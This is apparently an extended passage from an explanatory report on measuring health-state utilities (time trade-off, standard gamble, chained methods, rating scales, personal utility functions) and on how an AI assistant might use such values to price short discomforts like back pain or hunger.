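Loss aversion is one factor in both scores. In both interviews, the user starts from ten years with pain. Compared with that, nine healthy years would relieve the pain but take away a year, and the treatment offers a chance of the same relief but carries a risk of death. Someone who gives losses extra weight will give up less time and accept less risk, so both scores come out higher.

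Discounting, which means caring less about later years than earlier ones, affects only the TTO and normally lowers the score. The year the user gives up is the last of the ten. If they discount the future by 5% a year, that year is worth less to them than the others, which is partly why they gave it up, and L(9)/L(10) is about 0.92 instead of 0.90. Some people care more about later years, and then the TTO score is too high.

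People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which affects only the SG. A user who overweights a 5% risk of death will accept only a lower risk, and this raises the score. For very bad states, where people accept treatments with a small chance of success, the error can lower the score instead. De Boer and colleagues suspected something like this when their patients gave their current health an average of 0.77 on a rating scale but 0.97 in the SG, though the patients may instead have disliked taking risks.

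Anchoring comes from the interview because the search for a respondent's answer has to start at some value. Researchers had already found that the first sum mentioned affects how much people say they would pay, and *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the first offer has a similar effect in TTO. In the web experiment, 1,249 respondents in Norway each valued eight health states. In the main part, 484 people received first offers of zero to ten healthy years, on top of ten years of lead time in both lives. The researchers left out 73 of them who seemed not to have understood the task, for example because they valued the best state below the worst.

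Among the remaining 411 people, each extra year in the first offer raised the score by about 0.02, and scores differed by 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points. The effect was roughly twice as large with everyone included. It hardly shrank when the researchers dropped answers from people who said they were indifferent at the first offer, so hurrying to finish doesn't fully explain it.

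In Dixon and colleagues' interviews, the average score was 0.97 with no pain and 0.83 with pain of 5 out of 10. The first offer can therefore shift a score by more than this difference. A trained interviewer might reduce the effect by keeping people engaged, but the experiment took place online and did not test this. Augestad and colleagues also see no way to remove the bias afterwards, because nobody knows what a person would have answered without an anchor. However, the first offer had little effect on the order of the eight states or the distances between them. An assistant can therefore rely more on a user's answer that pain is worse than drowsiness than on a score of 0.90 for the pain.

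Scores also depend on the order of the offers. Attema and colleagues report that scores are 0.10 to 0.15 higher when the interviewer reduces the healthy time offered one unit at a time than when the offers alternate between high and low.

### People who won't trade at all

Many people refuse to give up any time to avoid a mild problem, so their TTO score for it is 1, the same as for full health. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, only 51% of 200 participants would trade any time to avoid the long-term effects of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a similar emergency), the mildest chronic condition in the study.

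When patients refuse to trade years of life, their time trade-off (TTO) scores can hide how much their pain matters to them. *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* compared patients' TTO scores for their own rheumatoid arthritis with their pain ratings and found a poor correlation. Excluding the patients who refused to trade strengthened the correlation to a moderate −0.38 for the interview and −0.47 for the computer version.

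*New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* lists three possible reasons for refusing: a sincere preference, a protest against the exercise, or an effect of how the task works. The Australian participants who were reluctant to give up years mentioned time with their families, hope for medical breakthroughs and the inherent value of life. Stalmeier and Roudijk's 2024 review, *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, found that religious people traded fewer years in seven of eight studies, and that people with advantages such as a job, more education, a spouse or children did so in 19 of 23.

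Stalmeier and Roudijk explain this with terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves against thoughts of death through self-esteem and shared values. The theory predicted the direction of most of the differences, but they tested it only on results that other researchers had already published. Simpler explanations also fit many of those results; for example, parents may just want to see their children grow up.

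None of these reasons has much to do with pain. A parent might refuse to give up even a week of life to be rid of a sore back, yet gladly pay €50 for an afternoon without the pain. An assistant would be wrong to take their score of 1 to mean that the pain doesn't matter to them.

### Correcting for loss aversion

If researchers know how much more heavily a person weighs losses than gains, they can try to correct for this. They write the weight on losses as λ (lambda). A λ of 1 means losses and gains count equally, and a λ of 2 means a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

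Suppose the user treats ten years with pain as the starting point. Nine healthy years would then give them nine years of better health, worth (1 − H) × L(9), and take away one year with pain, worth H × (L(10) − L(9)). At the indifference point the gain equals the loss after λ has magnified it. If every year counts the same and λ is 2:

(1 − H) × 9 = 2 × H × 1

This gives 9 = 11H, so H is 9/11, or about 0.82. The general formula, from Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, is:

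H = L(T) / (λL(10) + (1 − λ)L(T))

The correction lowers the user's score from 0.90 to 0.82. The loss from a year of pain therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.18 of a healthy year, so relief is worth almost twice as much.

The same reasoning works for the SG, except that the gain and the loss each carry a probability. With w(p) for the weight a person gives to a probability p, the formula is:

H = w(p) / (w(p) + λw(1 − p))

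If the user weighs probabilities correctly, a p of 0.95 and a λ of 2 give 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If they also exaggerate the risk to the typical degree that Lipman, Brouwer and Attema measured in 2019, a 5% risk counts as nearly 8% and the score falls to about 0.86.

Neither formula helps with people who refuse to trade. When T is 10, the TTO formula gives 1 whatever the value of λ.

That 2019 study tested whether the corrections would make the two methods agree. Ninety-nine students in Rotterdam took part, and the analysis included 97 of them. Each student valued three health states with both methods, then answered questions that measured their loss aversion, how they weighted probabilities and how much they valued additional years. The median loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 2.

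| Health state | TTO | SG | Corrected TTO | Corrected SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 (slight problems with walking and usual activities) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 31221 (moderate problems with walking, slight pain, slight problems with usual activities) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 32341 (severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight with self-care) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

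After the correction, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. This gives Bleichrodt's explanation limited support, because the gap closed only when Lipman and colleagues used each student's measured values directly. When they fitted standard curves to the same answers, a gap of about 0.1 remained. The gap is sometimes smaller even before correction, averaging only 0.03 in a later experiment, *A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble*.

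Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. A score of 0.49 implies that ten years with slight problems in walking and daily activities are worth less than five healthy years. The Dutch value set gives the same state 0.876. Part of the difference probably comes from the young and healthy sample, but the uncorrected scores were already low, and the correction took them further from the Dutch figure. The students also weren't very consistent, and 29 of them valued a state below another that was no better on any dimension.

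The 2022 study tested the TTO correction with 150 members of the Dutch public, mostly in video interviews of about an hour. After the TTO questions, the interviewer measured their loss aversion and discounting. Respondents then saw their TTO scores and could change them. For state 13313, with moderate problems in self-care, usual activities and mood, the average score was 0.80. Respondents' revisions lowered it to 0.76, while the correction lowered it to 0.70. For other states too, the correction generally lowered scores more than respondents' revisions did.

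Nearly all of the reduction came from loss aversion. Discounting mattered little on average, because people who cared more about early years balanced out those who cared more about later ones. This balance helps when building a value set, which averages over many people, but not when estimating one user's values, because that user may belong to either group.

### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Some economists treat expected utility as the standard for rational choice, which makes loss aversion an error. Others regard loss aversion as part of what people want. Lipman and his co-authors take no side in the 2019 study, and three years later they still describe whether and how to account for loss aversion as an open question.

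The best argument for removing it is that the answer depends on how the interviewer sets up the trade. Suppose the interviewer keeps the nine healthy years fixed and asks how many years with pain would be just as good. The pain is now the loss, and people want many more years to make up for it. According to Attema and colleagues, this generally makes TTO scores much lower. The pain is the same in both versions, so a measure of how bad it is should not depend on which duration is fixed.

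Respondents' own revisions also support this, but only weakly. In the 2022 study, between 21% and 47% of respondents lowered their score, depending on the health state, and between 7% and 29% raised it. For most states, the largest group kept their score unchanged. Those respondents may have been satisfied with it, confused, or anchored on the number in front of them.

But someone who refuses to give up a year of life after careful thought has not obviously miscalculated. People can know that they hate losing what they have and want others to respect that. The correction also assumes that there is a true utility behind the answer. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, since the task itself may shape the preference. If it does, the corrected value of 0.82 is no more genuine than 0.90, which at least follows directly from what the user said.

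Which view an assistant takes can change what it should buy. Suppose the user would pay €20 for an extra hour of healthy life. An hour without pain is then worth €2 to them at 0.90 and about €3.60 at 0.82. If a treatment costs €3 for each pain-free hour, the assistant should buy it if it regards loss aversion as an error and uses 0.82, but not if it regards loss aversion as a preference and uses 0.90.

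Both views lead to the same decision, however, when the assistant only compares one discomfort with another of the same length. If λ is the same for every state, the correction changes the scores but not their order. If the user's scores are 0.90 for the pain and 0.93 for the drowsiness, the drowsy afternoon is better than the painful one before and after the correction. The dispute matters when the assistant weighs comfort against money, travel or time.

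Where it does matter, correcting for loss aversion seems more sensible, because in the interview the user stands to lose a year of life, which nobody loses when an assistant books a taxi or buys a heat patch. The extra weight they put on that year reflects how they feel about dying sooner, so we learn almost nothing from it about their back pain. This argument doesn't assume that loss aversion is irrational, and it doesn't cover losses in the actual decision. If the user is reluctant to part with money they already have, or with a clear head they need for work, the assistant can ask whether they want that reluctance to count.

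The assistant won't know the user's λ. In the 2022 study, the middle half of respondents had values from 1.29 to 3.42. For a user who stopped at nine years, those two values give corrected scores of 0.87 and 0.72. λ isn't a fixed trait either. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, measured it four times in each of 104 students, using a different health state each time. The medians stayed near 2, but between 37% and 49% of the students, depending on the definition, changed category between states, for instance from loss averse to the opposite. The researchers warn against applying the median to an individual. An assistant can instead calculate scores for the whole range of λ, and if 0.72 and 0.87 lead to different decisions, it should ask the user about the decision itself.

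### How the two methods do on the four tests

Both methods give each person a score, and the scores vary widely between people. Among the people Dixon and colleagues interviewed, values for pain of 4 out of 10 ranged from 0.325 to 0.975. It is less clear how much of this variation is about pain. The strongest pattern in Essink-Bot and colleagues' data was a general tendency to give high or low TTO scores whatever the state, which accounted for 42% of the variance. This tendency was unrelated to people's ratings of the states on a simple line, or to their age, sex or health. In one group of 27 people, the ten-year TTO scores were 0.24 to 0.43 below average, while their ratings were only 0.05 to 0.16 below. These people may care less about living longer, or they may have understood the task differently. In either case, an assistant that treated their scores as a direct measure of suffering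 would conclude that they suffer much more than others do.

Both methods are poorly suited to short, mild discomforts. A TTO that moves in half-year steps can't detect a problem that someone would give up two months in ten years to avoid. Researchers have also seldom measured utilities for brief illnesses. Morimoto and Fukui collected 907 utilities for chronic conditions and only 86 for acute ones. In the pilot for *Health-related quality of life anticipated with different management strategies*, respondents could not make sense of the ordinary TTO when it was used for a short illness, and versions for short episodes need a different design.

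The standard gamble is more adaptable because its worst outcome doesn't have to be death. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?*, an interviewer could offer a choice between a certain good result and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. An assistant could ask the user to choose between certain slight pain and a gamble between no pain and severe pain. The answers would place slight pain on a scale between two outcomes the user may actually face, though people can still misjudge the probabilities.

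A minute per health state doesn't include preparation. Janssen and colleagues' respondents first worked through an example with a trained interviewer, who stayed to help throughout. In an earlier online study without an interviewer, the median time per state was 17 seconds, only 60% of respondents found the instructions clear, and many implausibly valued mild states as no better than being dead. Unlike a web form, an AI assistant could explain the task and answer questions, but it would still have to ask users about death before recommending a painkiller. One of the 150 people in the 2022 study ended the interview early because they objected on religious grounds to trading years of life. Measuring loss aversion adds more questions, though *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) derived utilities and a measure of loss aversion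 from the same gambles, which might avoid some of them.

The little evidence on whether answers last is not encouraging. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* repeated its questions after 3 to 16 days. Agreement was moderate for TTO, with large differences between groups, and better for simple ratings. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was between 0.22 and 0.38 for TTO and SG. This means that if one teenager scored a state higher than another did, the second round confirmed that order only somewhat more often than it reversed it. Adults may be more consistent, but neither study covers the case an assistant would face, an adult with ordinary back pain who answers the same questions a month later.

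## Putting a value on discomfort that lasts hours or days

A user with a bad back asks whether a heat patch is worth buying for one day of pain. If the pain gives that day a health utility of 0.6, the user loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a day in full health, or a little under ten hours. The ordinary time trade-off and standard gamble measure losses against a whole imagined life, and both are far too coarse to detect one this small.

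If a painful day has a utility of 0.6, a user in a ten-year time trade-off (TTO) would have to say that ten years containing that day are as good as ten healthy years minus about ten hours. Interviewers change the time in much larger steps than that. In the standard gamble, the matching risk of death is 0.4 divided by 3,650 days, or about 1 in 9,000. Few people could say whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 9,000 but refuse 1 in 4,500, although accepting the second would put the day's utility at about 0.2. Many would refuse any risk at all, so their score would again be 1, the same as for a day without pain.

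Researchers could make the imagined life only as long as the illness, so that a person chooses between living 14 days with symptoms and living fewer days in good health, with death at the end of both. Shen, Breckons and colleagues (2019), in *Using Time Trade-Off Methods to Elicit Short-Term Utilities Associated with Treatments*, call this choice unrealistic. Someone with two weeks to live would probably think more about their family than about a sore wound.

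### Giving up days at the end of life

For *Health-state valuations for pertussis*, Lee, Salomon and colleagues (2005) telephoned 515 people in Massachusetts who had recently had pertussis (whooping cough) or whose teenage children had. They randomly assigned people to imagine each symptom lasting either eight weeks or a lifetime, then asked each person to name the most time they would give up from the end of their life to avoid it. Only 303 people (59%) answered all these questions and seemed to the interviewer to understand them.

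The median adult would give up 14 days to avoid eight weeks of severe cough with vomiting and broken sleep. The average was 99 days, longer than the illness, because a few people offered very large amounts. The median adult would give up no time to avoid a sore arm after a vaccination.

Giving up 14 days to avoid 56 suggests a utility of 1 − 14/56, or 0.75. But the 14 days are decades away, so discounting matters far more here than in a ten-year TTO. If someone with 40 years to live discounts the future by 3% a year, each of those days counts for about 0.3 of a day now. The loss shrinks to about four days and the utility rises to 0.92. At 10% a year, it is above 0.99. Lee and colleagues' average scores for adults with severe cough rose in the same way, from 0.58 without discounting to 0.81 at 3% and 0.97 at 10%. An assistant that used this question would need to know the user's discount rate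 to judge how bad the cough was for them.

Asking people to imagine that a short illness lasts for life means they don't have to trade tiny amounts of time, but it changes their answers. Parents' answers gave a teenager's severe cough a utility of 0.67 over eight weeks and 0.83 over a lifetime, so the loss per day was only about half as large for the lifetime version. The adults' answers differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that people give up a few days easily but resist giving up years. The symptoms ranked in nearly the same order in both versions.

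### Comparing a short episode with a worse one

In a chained time trade-off, people compare the discomfort with a worse short episode instead of death. The interviewer chooses an anchor state, j, which has to be worse than the discomfort, h, but better than being dead. The person then says how many days of j would be as bad as a fixed number of days of h, with a return to full health after either. If x days of j are as bad as t days of h, the total losses are equal:

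(1 − U(h)) × t = (1 − U(j)) × x

Rearranging this gives the utility of the discomfort:

U(h) = 1 − (1 − U(j)) × x/t

Suppose the user finds ten days of back pain as bad as four days of flu, and a day of flu has a utility of 0.5. Each day of back pain then has a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.8. The formula assumes that four days of flu are four times as bad as one, which is false if the first day is the worst.

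Researchers also have to measure the flu's utility of 0.5. They usually do this by asking the same person to value the flu in an ordinary TTO, which brings death back into the interview. An error at this step affects every other score. If the flu's utility were 0.3, the back pain's would be 0.72, and if it were 0.7, the back pain's would be 0.88.

Finding a suitable anchor can be difficult. Shen, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Conducting a Time Trade-Off Study Alongside a Clinical Trial*, describe preparing interviews for a British trial of two operations on a narrowed urethra. Their first anchor, "chronic pain", was debilitating pain with no relief. Many people in the pilot thought it worse than being dead, so it could not serve as a point between death and the milder states. The researchers renamed it "severe pain" and changed the description so that the patient could still manage basic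 self-care. They also shortened the period from 28 days to 14 and added a longer practice session, because people were still confused after three rounds of piloting.

In the study, 40 men eligible for the trial valued two weeks of side effects from each operation. Half used the chained method and half used an ordinary TTO over the same 14 days. The table gives the average utilities for the 38 men with usable answers, adjusted for differences such as age and income.

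| Two weeks of side effects | Ordinary TTO | Chained TTO |
|---|---|---|
| Urethrotomy (internal cut), mild | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Urethrotomy, moderate | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Urethrotomy, severe | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Urethroplasty (open surgery), mild | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Urethroplasty, moderate | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Urethroplasty, severe | 0.39 | 0.29 |

None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the groups were too small to show that the methods agree. For the first row, the true chained score could plausibly be between 0.10 lower and 0.15 higher than the ordinary one. The men also valued three general health states. For the worst, the chained score was significantly higher than the ordinary one, at 0.77 against 0.59. Shen and colleagues could not explain why the pattern reversed.

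Of the two men missing from the chained group, one did not want to value the anchor and the other would not trade it against death. An assistant could often skip valuing the anchor, because its utility, U(j), cancels out when the assistant only has to compare two discomforts. If ten days of back pain are as bad as four days of flu, and ten drowsy days are as bad as three days of flu, then a day of back pain is a third worse than a drowsy day, whatever the utility of flu.

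Money can also replace death as the reference point. If the user would pay €30 to skip a day of flu, avoiding a day of back pain is worth €12 to them. The price of the flu may be unreliable, but the assistant needs only one such price to value every discomfort the user has compared with flu. It is less clear whether the user would make the same comparisons next month. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which chained TTO was consistent and reliable, while Shen and colleagues say this still needs testing within the same person.

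### A certain bad day or a gamble on a worse one

The standard gamble can be chained in the same way. The person chooses between a certain day in state h and a gamble with a probability p of a day in full health and otherwise a day in the anchor state. If they find the two equally good:

U(h) = p + (1 − p) × U(j)

Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* to value one-day seizures in people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They chose it because weighing a single day against immediate death would be extremely difficult and probably bias the answers. In an online survey, 302 UK adults marked their choices in a table where the chance of full health changed in steps of ten percentage points. The anchor state was 45433, in which a person cannot wash or dress, has severe problems with walking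 and usual activities, and has moderate pain and anxiety.

The anchor's average utility was 0.318. If someone gives the anchor that value and is indifferent between the seizure and a gamble with a 42% chance of full health and a 58% chance of the anchor, the seizure has a utility of 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.318, or about 0.60. The average utilities for the seizures were 0.607 for one during which the person stays aware, 0.593 for one with impaired awareness and 0.522 for a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves convulsions and loss of consciousness.

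These figures depend on an anchor that respondents valued as if it lasted ten years and then used for a single day. The older British value set gives the same anchor a value of 0.100, which would lower the 0.60 in the example to 0.48. Another result suggests that the short and long scales don't match. Living for ten years with one fully aware seizure a year scored 0.504, which would make an average day in those years worse than the day of the seizure. But the long-term description included worry and social isolation, so part of the difference may be real.

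About two thirds of respondents said they fully understood the tasks, but 56% found them at least a little difficult. Robinson and colleagues note that people may have favoured the middle of the table. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.37 to 0.38 for the three seizures. We can't tell from a single survey how much of this variation reflects real differences between people and how much reflects confusion.

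### Paying in sleep or waiting time

Two other methods replace death with something milder. In the sleep trade-off, people say how long they would spend in dreamless, unrefreshing sleep to avoid a short illness. If the user would sleep two hours to avoid five hours of headache, and the sleep counts as time lost, the headache has a utility of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Hours of sleep are on about the same scale as the discomforts an assistant deals with, and the question is easy to ask in a chat.

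Lee and colleagues decided against it for whooping cough because the illness disturbs most patients' sleep, which could distort their answers. The same problem would arise with an exhausted user, who may find two hours of unconsciousness attractive even if the question describes the sleep as unrefreshing. The assistant would then overestimate how bad the tiredness is.

In the waiting trade-off, which is for medical tests, patients say how much longer they would wait for a result to have a comfortable test instead of an unpleasant one. Lee and colleagues find it useful for diagnostic procedures but not very useful for infections. The appointment case is similar, because the user weighs days of waiting against a tiring bus journey. However, waiting is worse for someone who fears bad news than for someone who needs a routine check, so an answer in days of waiting would help with that appointment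 but might be misleading for the next one.

### From a pain rating to a utility

A user is more likely to tell an assistant "my back is a seven today" than to answer any of these questions. The Cardiff interviews by Dixon and colleagues give an average utility for each point on the 0–10 pain scale.

| Pain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
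| Utility | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Each point of pain relief is worth more when the pain is severe. Reducing pain from 3 to 1 gains about 0.03, while reducing it from 7 to 5 gains 0.26. An assistant that counted every point equally would spend too much on minor aches and too little on severe pain.

The table is a rough guide to one afternoon of pain, because the people in Cardiff imagined pain that lasted ten years. They also imagined having some problems with usual activities, which is one reason even a pain score of 0 falls short of full health. Some answers also didn't make sense. Of the 48 people who valued pain scores of both 2 and 6, nine gave the two the same utility and five gave the milder pain a lower utility than the worse pain. Astellas, a maker of pain medicines, funded the study and employed three of its authors.

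### The price of one painful day

Pain of 7 has a utility close to the 0.6 in the heat patch example. Someone who spends a day at 0.6 loses 0.4 of a healthy day, or about 0.0011 QALY (0.4/365). To turn this into money, an assistant could use the threshold of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the public health service in England on which medicines are worth their price. NICE's standard range for new medicines is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At those rates, sparing someone the painful day is worth about £27 to £38, so the assistant would pay £20 but not £50 for a heat patch that removed all the pain.

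The calculation is correct, but it gives a figure for public spending. NICE explains that the government decides how much to spend on health in a tax-funded health service. Until April 2026, the range was £20,000 to £30,000, which valued the same day at £22 to £33. The increase in the range added about £5 to the value of the painful day, without any change in how much people mind pain. According to Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), the health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament that the increase was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. For treatments of very rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000, which values the same loss of health at £110 to £329.

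A public service has good reason to use the same price for rich and poor patients, but a user spending their own money has to consider what else they need it for. When Lee and colleagues asked respondents what they would pay to avoid each illness, people with higher incomes offered more. Users also differ in how much they mind pain. In Cardiff, individual utilities for pain of 7 ranged from −0.379 to 0.975. Even at a fixed £25,000 per QALY, avoiding a day of that pain would be worth about £94 for the person with the lowest utility and £2 for the person with the highest.

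The public figure gives especially strange results for short discomforts. At £35,000 a year, an hour of healthy life is worth only £4. An assistant that applied this rate to the late dinner would accept €10 for an extra hour of hunger even if it believed being hungry was as bad as being dead. The user whose indifference point is €12 would reasonably refuse.

It is hard to tell from the whooping cough study whether most people's own price is higher or lower than the public one. The median adult would pay $750 to avoid eight weeks of severe cough. With 3% discounting, the median utility was 0.95, so the illness was equivalent to losing 2.8 healthy days, worth roughly £190 to £270 at the current NICE range. Without discounting, the median adult would give up 14 days, worth about £960 to £1,340. The comparison is crude because it sets American dollars from the early 2000s against today's pounds,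 but the choice of discount rate affects the result more than the currency does.

### Tiredness and hunger in health questionnaires

An assistant can look up a utility only for something a questionnaire measures. The *EQ 5D 5L questionnaire* (2024) has no item for fatigue or hunger, so it can miss them entirely. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) calculate in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that 44.6% of adults in the 2017 Health Survey for England reported no problems on any of the five dimensions. All of them get a utility of 1, although some were surely tired or hungry when they filled in the form.

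A new value set doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the same five dimensions as before and its values still come from trading years of life. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 adults, and NICE has used its values since 27 August 2026. Even for pain, the choice of value set matters. Cheng and colleagues scored the same survey answers with this set and an earlier one for England. The averages for all adults were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the earlier one, but for people who described their health as very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313, mainly because the two sets weight pain differently.

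The EQ-HWB-S, a newer and broader questionnaire on health and wellbeing, includes an item on exhaustion, and researchers have tested extra "bolt-on" items on sleep and tiredness for the EQ-5D. Neither questionnaire has an item on hunger, which makes sense for tools that compare medical treatments, since ordinary hunger is not an illness.

Researchers can also value any state from a written description, even if no questionnaire item covers it. One description in the whooping cough study combined a low fever, headache, body ache and reduced energy after a vaccination. The median adult would give up 2.5 days of life to avoid eight weeks of it. That figure covers all four symptoms together, so it gives no separate value for reduced energy.

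For hunger, an assistant could ask a chained question anchored in the user's own life, such as how many hours of last Tuesday's headache would be as bad as six hours without food. If the user says two, each hungry hour is on average a third as bad as an hour of the headache. If the user had rated the headache at 7, a utility loss of 0.43, the average utility of the hungry hours is 1 − 0.43 × 2/6, or about 0.86. But the sixth hour without food is probably much worse than the first, so this average could be badly wrong for a user who has already waited five hours for dinner. For the delivery offer, the assistant should ask about the one extra hour.

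## Ratings and weights that describe one person

Chained questions can be used to value hunger or headaches that last only hours, but the user still has to compare two imagined periods. Rating is easier because the user only has to mark a point on a line. Some researchers build a full set of personal values from such marks in less than ten minutes. But it is hard to know what the marks mean and whether the user would put them in the same place again.

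### Marking a discomfort on a line

A visual analogue scale (VAS) is a line with a description at each end, usually numbered from 0 to 100. In valuation studies, the ends may be the best and worst health a person can imagine, or full health and being dead. The person marks where a health state belongs between them. If being dead is at 0 and full health is at 100, a mark at 85 gives a utility of 0.85. A pain rating from 0 to 10 differs because it measures how strong the pain is rather than how bad it is to live with.

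People tend to avoid marking the ends of the line. This matters most for mild problems, because they belong near the top. If a user won't mark anything above 90, a slight headache that should be rated 98 loses 10 points instead of 2 and looks five times as bad as it is.

People also spread their answers over the whole line, whatever they are rating. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, call this response spreading and consider it common. A user who rates only hunger, drowsiness and a sore back might put them at 80, 55 and 30. If the list also included a kidney stone and a broken hip, the same three might move up to 95, 88 and 80. The gap between drowsiness and back pain would then shrink from 25 points to 8, even though the user minds both as much as before.

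A more basic objection is that users give up nothing when they mark the scale. A user can put back pain at 50 without agreeing to give up half of anything to be rid of it. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2026) explains that health economists have tended to reject the VAS because it doesn't involve choices, which NICE requires.

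The economists Parkin and Devlin, whom Dowie and colleagues cite, counter that placing several health states on one line does involve choosing and trading between them, and that the other methods have biases too. The second point is hard to dispute, given how far the first offer can shift a time trade-off (TTO) score. According to a 2023 review that Dowie and colleagues also quote, researchers regard the VAS as easier than TTO and the standard gamble, and as more sensitive to symptoms.

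That sensitivity is useful for an assistant, because someone who refuses to trade any time in a TTO can still rate a sore back at 85. Ratings also seem to stay consistent when people repeat them. Moolla and colleagues cite Spanish, British and Dutch studies of the VAS with intraclass correlations between 0.78 and 0.94. An intraclass correlation is 1 when everyone repeats their answer exactly, and close to 0 when a person's first answer doesn't help predict their second.

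However, marks on a line don't show how much of one symptom a user would trade for another. If a user marks back pain at 85 and drowsiness at 90 on a line where 100 is best, an assistant can conclude that they mind the pain more, but not that the pain is one and a half times as bad, because five points near the top of the line may not mean the same as five points in the middle.

### Asking for the parts of a preference

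In *A new method for valuing health*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask about each part of a preference directly and then combine the parts with a formula. TTO studies instead infer the parts from many people's judgements of whole health states. With direct questions, one person's answers are enough to produce a personal utility function (PUF).

People often form such preferences while answering, so Devlin and colleagues' interviewers showed respondents charts of their answers, discussed any contradictions and encouraged them to change their minds. The online version by Schneider and colleagues, OPUF (online elicitation of personal utility functions), keeps most of the steps but has no interviewer.

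The method can be applied to the user with back pain who is deciding about the painkiller. The dimensions that matter here are pain, exhaustion and daily activities. The EQ-HWB-S covers all three, but for simplicity this example gives each the same five levels, from no problems to extreme problems.

The user first rates slight, moderate and severe problems on a scale from 0 (extreme problems) to 100 (no problems). Suppose they rate slight problems 80, moderate 50 and severe 20. A slight problem is then a fifth as bad for them as an extreme one, and a moderate problem is half as bad.

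Next, the user ranks the three problems at their worst and puts extreme pain first, so pain becomes the reference for the swing weights. A swing is an improvement from the worst level of a dimension to the best. Going from extreme pain to none counts as 100 points. The user rates the swing for exhaustion at 60 points and the swing for daily activities at 40, relative to pain.

To compare the two afternoons, the assistant multiplies each weight by the share lost at that level.

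| Dimension | Swing weight | Without the tablet | Points lost | With the tablet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 100 | moderate | 50 | slight | 20 |
| Exhaustion | 60 | none | 0 | moderate | 30 |
| Daily activities | 40 | none | 0 | slight | 8 |
| Total | | | 50 | | 58 |

By these answers, the user is slightly better off with the sore back. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers divide each weight by the sum of the weights, here 200, and subtract the losses from 1:

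V = 1 − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

Each w is a normalised weight (0.5 for pain, 0.3 for exhaustion and 0.2 for daily activities), and each d is the share lost. The afternoon without the tablet scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The afternoon with it scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.71.

The assistant can also work out how much the decision depends on each answer. The tablet gains the user 30 points on pain and loses them 8 on daily activities, so it is worth taking if the drowsiness takes away less than 22 points. For moderate exhaustion, this means a swing weight below 44, so the tablet would be worth taking for a user who answered 40 instead of 60.

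Adding up the losses assumes that each problem is equally bad whatever else is wrong. But if pain would keep the user from working anyway, being drowsy as well can be less of a loss. Devlin and colleagues tested the assumption by asking whether a one-level improvement was worth more to someone with no other problems or to someone with a moderate problem elsewhere. If the assumption held, the improvement would be worth the same to both, but more than 70% of people said it was worth more to the person with no other problems. Some of them may have picked the option that left the person healthier overall. Schneider and colleagues note that when researchers add interactions between problems to their models of population averages, the models often fit only slightly better.

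OPUF also simplifies the EQ-5D-5L by using one set of level ratings for every dimension. In Devlin and colleagues' interviews, people rated the moderate level separately for each dimension, and only 12 of 76 gave it the same rating every time. An assistant that deals with two or three discomforts could easily ask about the levels of each one separately.

### From points to euros

The 8-point difference between the two afternoons is enough to choose between them, but not to decide what either is worth in money, because swing weights compare discomforts only with each other. A user who hates all discomfort and one who barely minds it could give the same weights, even though the first would pay €50 for a painless afternoon and the second €2.

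OPUF uses being dead as the outside reference point. Participants first choose between being dead and the worst state in the questionnaire. Those who prefer being dead make up to five more choices, which the program uses to find a state they consider about equal to being dead. The others mark the worst state on a line between being dead and having no health problems. The program then rescales all the person's losses so that being dead has a value of 0. This last step is called anchoring, but it is unrelated to the anchoring bias, in which a starting number influences people's later estimates.

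If we priced an afternoon of pain this way, the price would depend, oddly, on how the person compares extreme illness with being dead. Dowie and colleagues calculate scores for a depressed patient, keeping the patient's weights the same but changing their view of being dead. If the patient very strongly prefers the worst state to being dead, talking therapy raises their score from 0.80 to 0.83. With the opposite preference, it raises the score from 0.63 to 0.69. At a fixed price per QALY, the same relief would be worth about twice as much in the second case.

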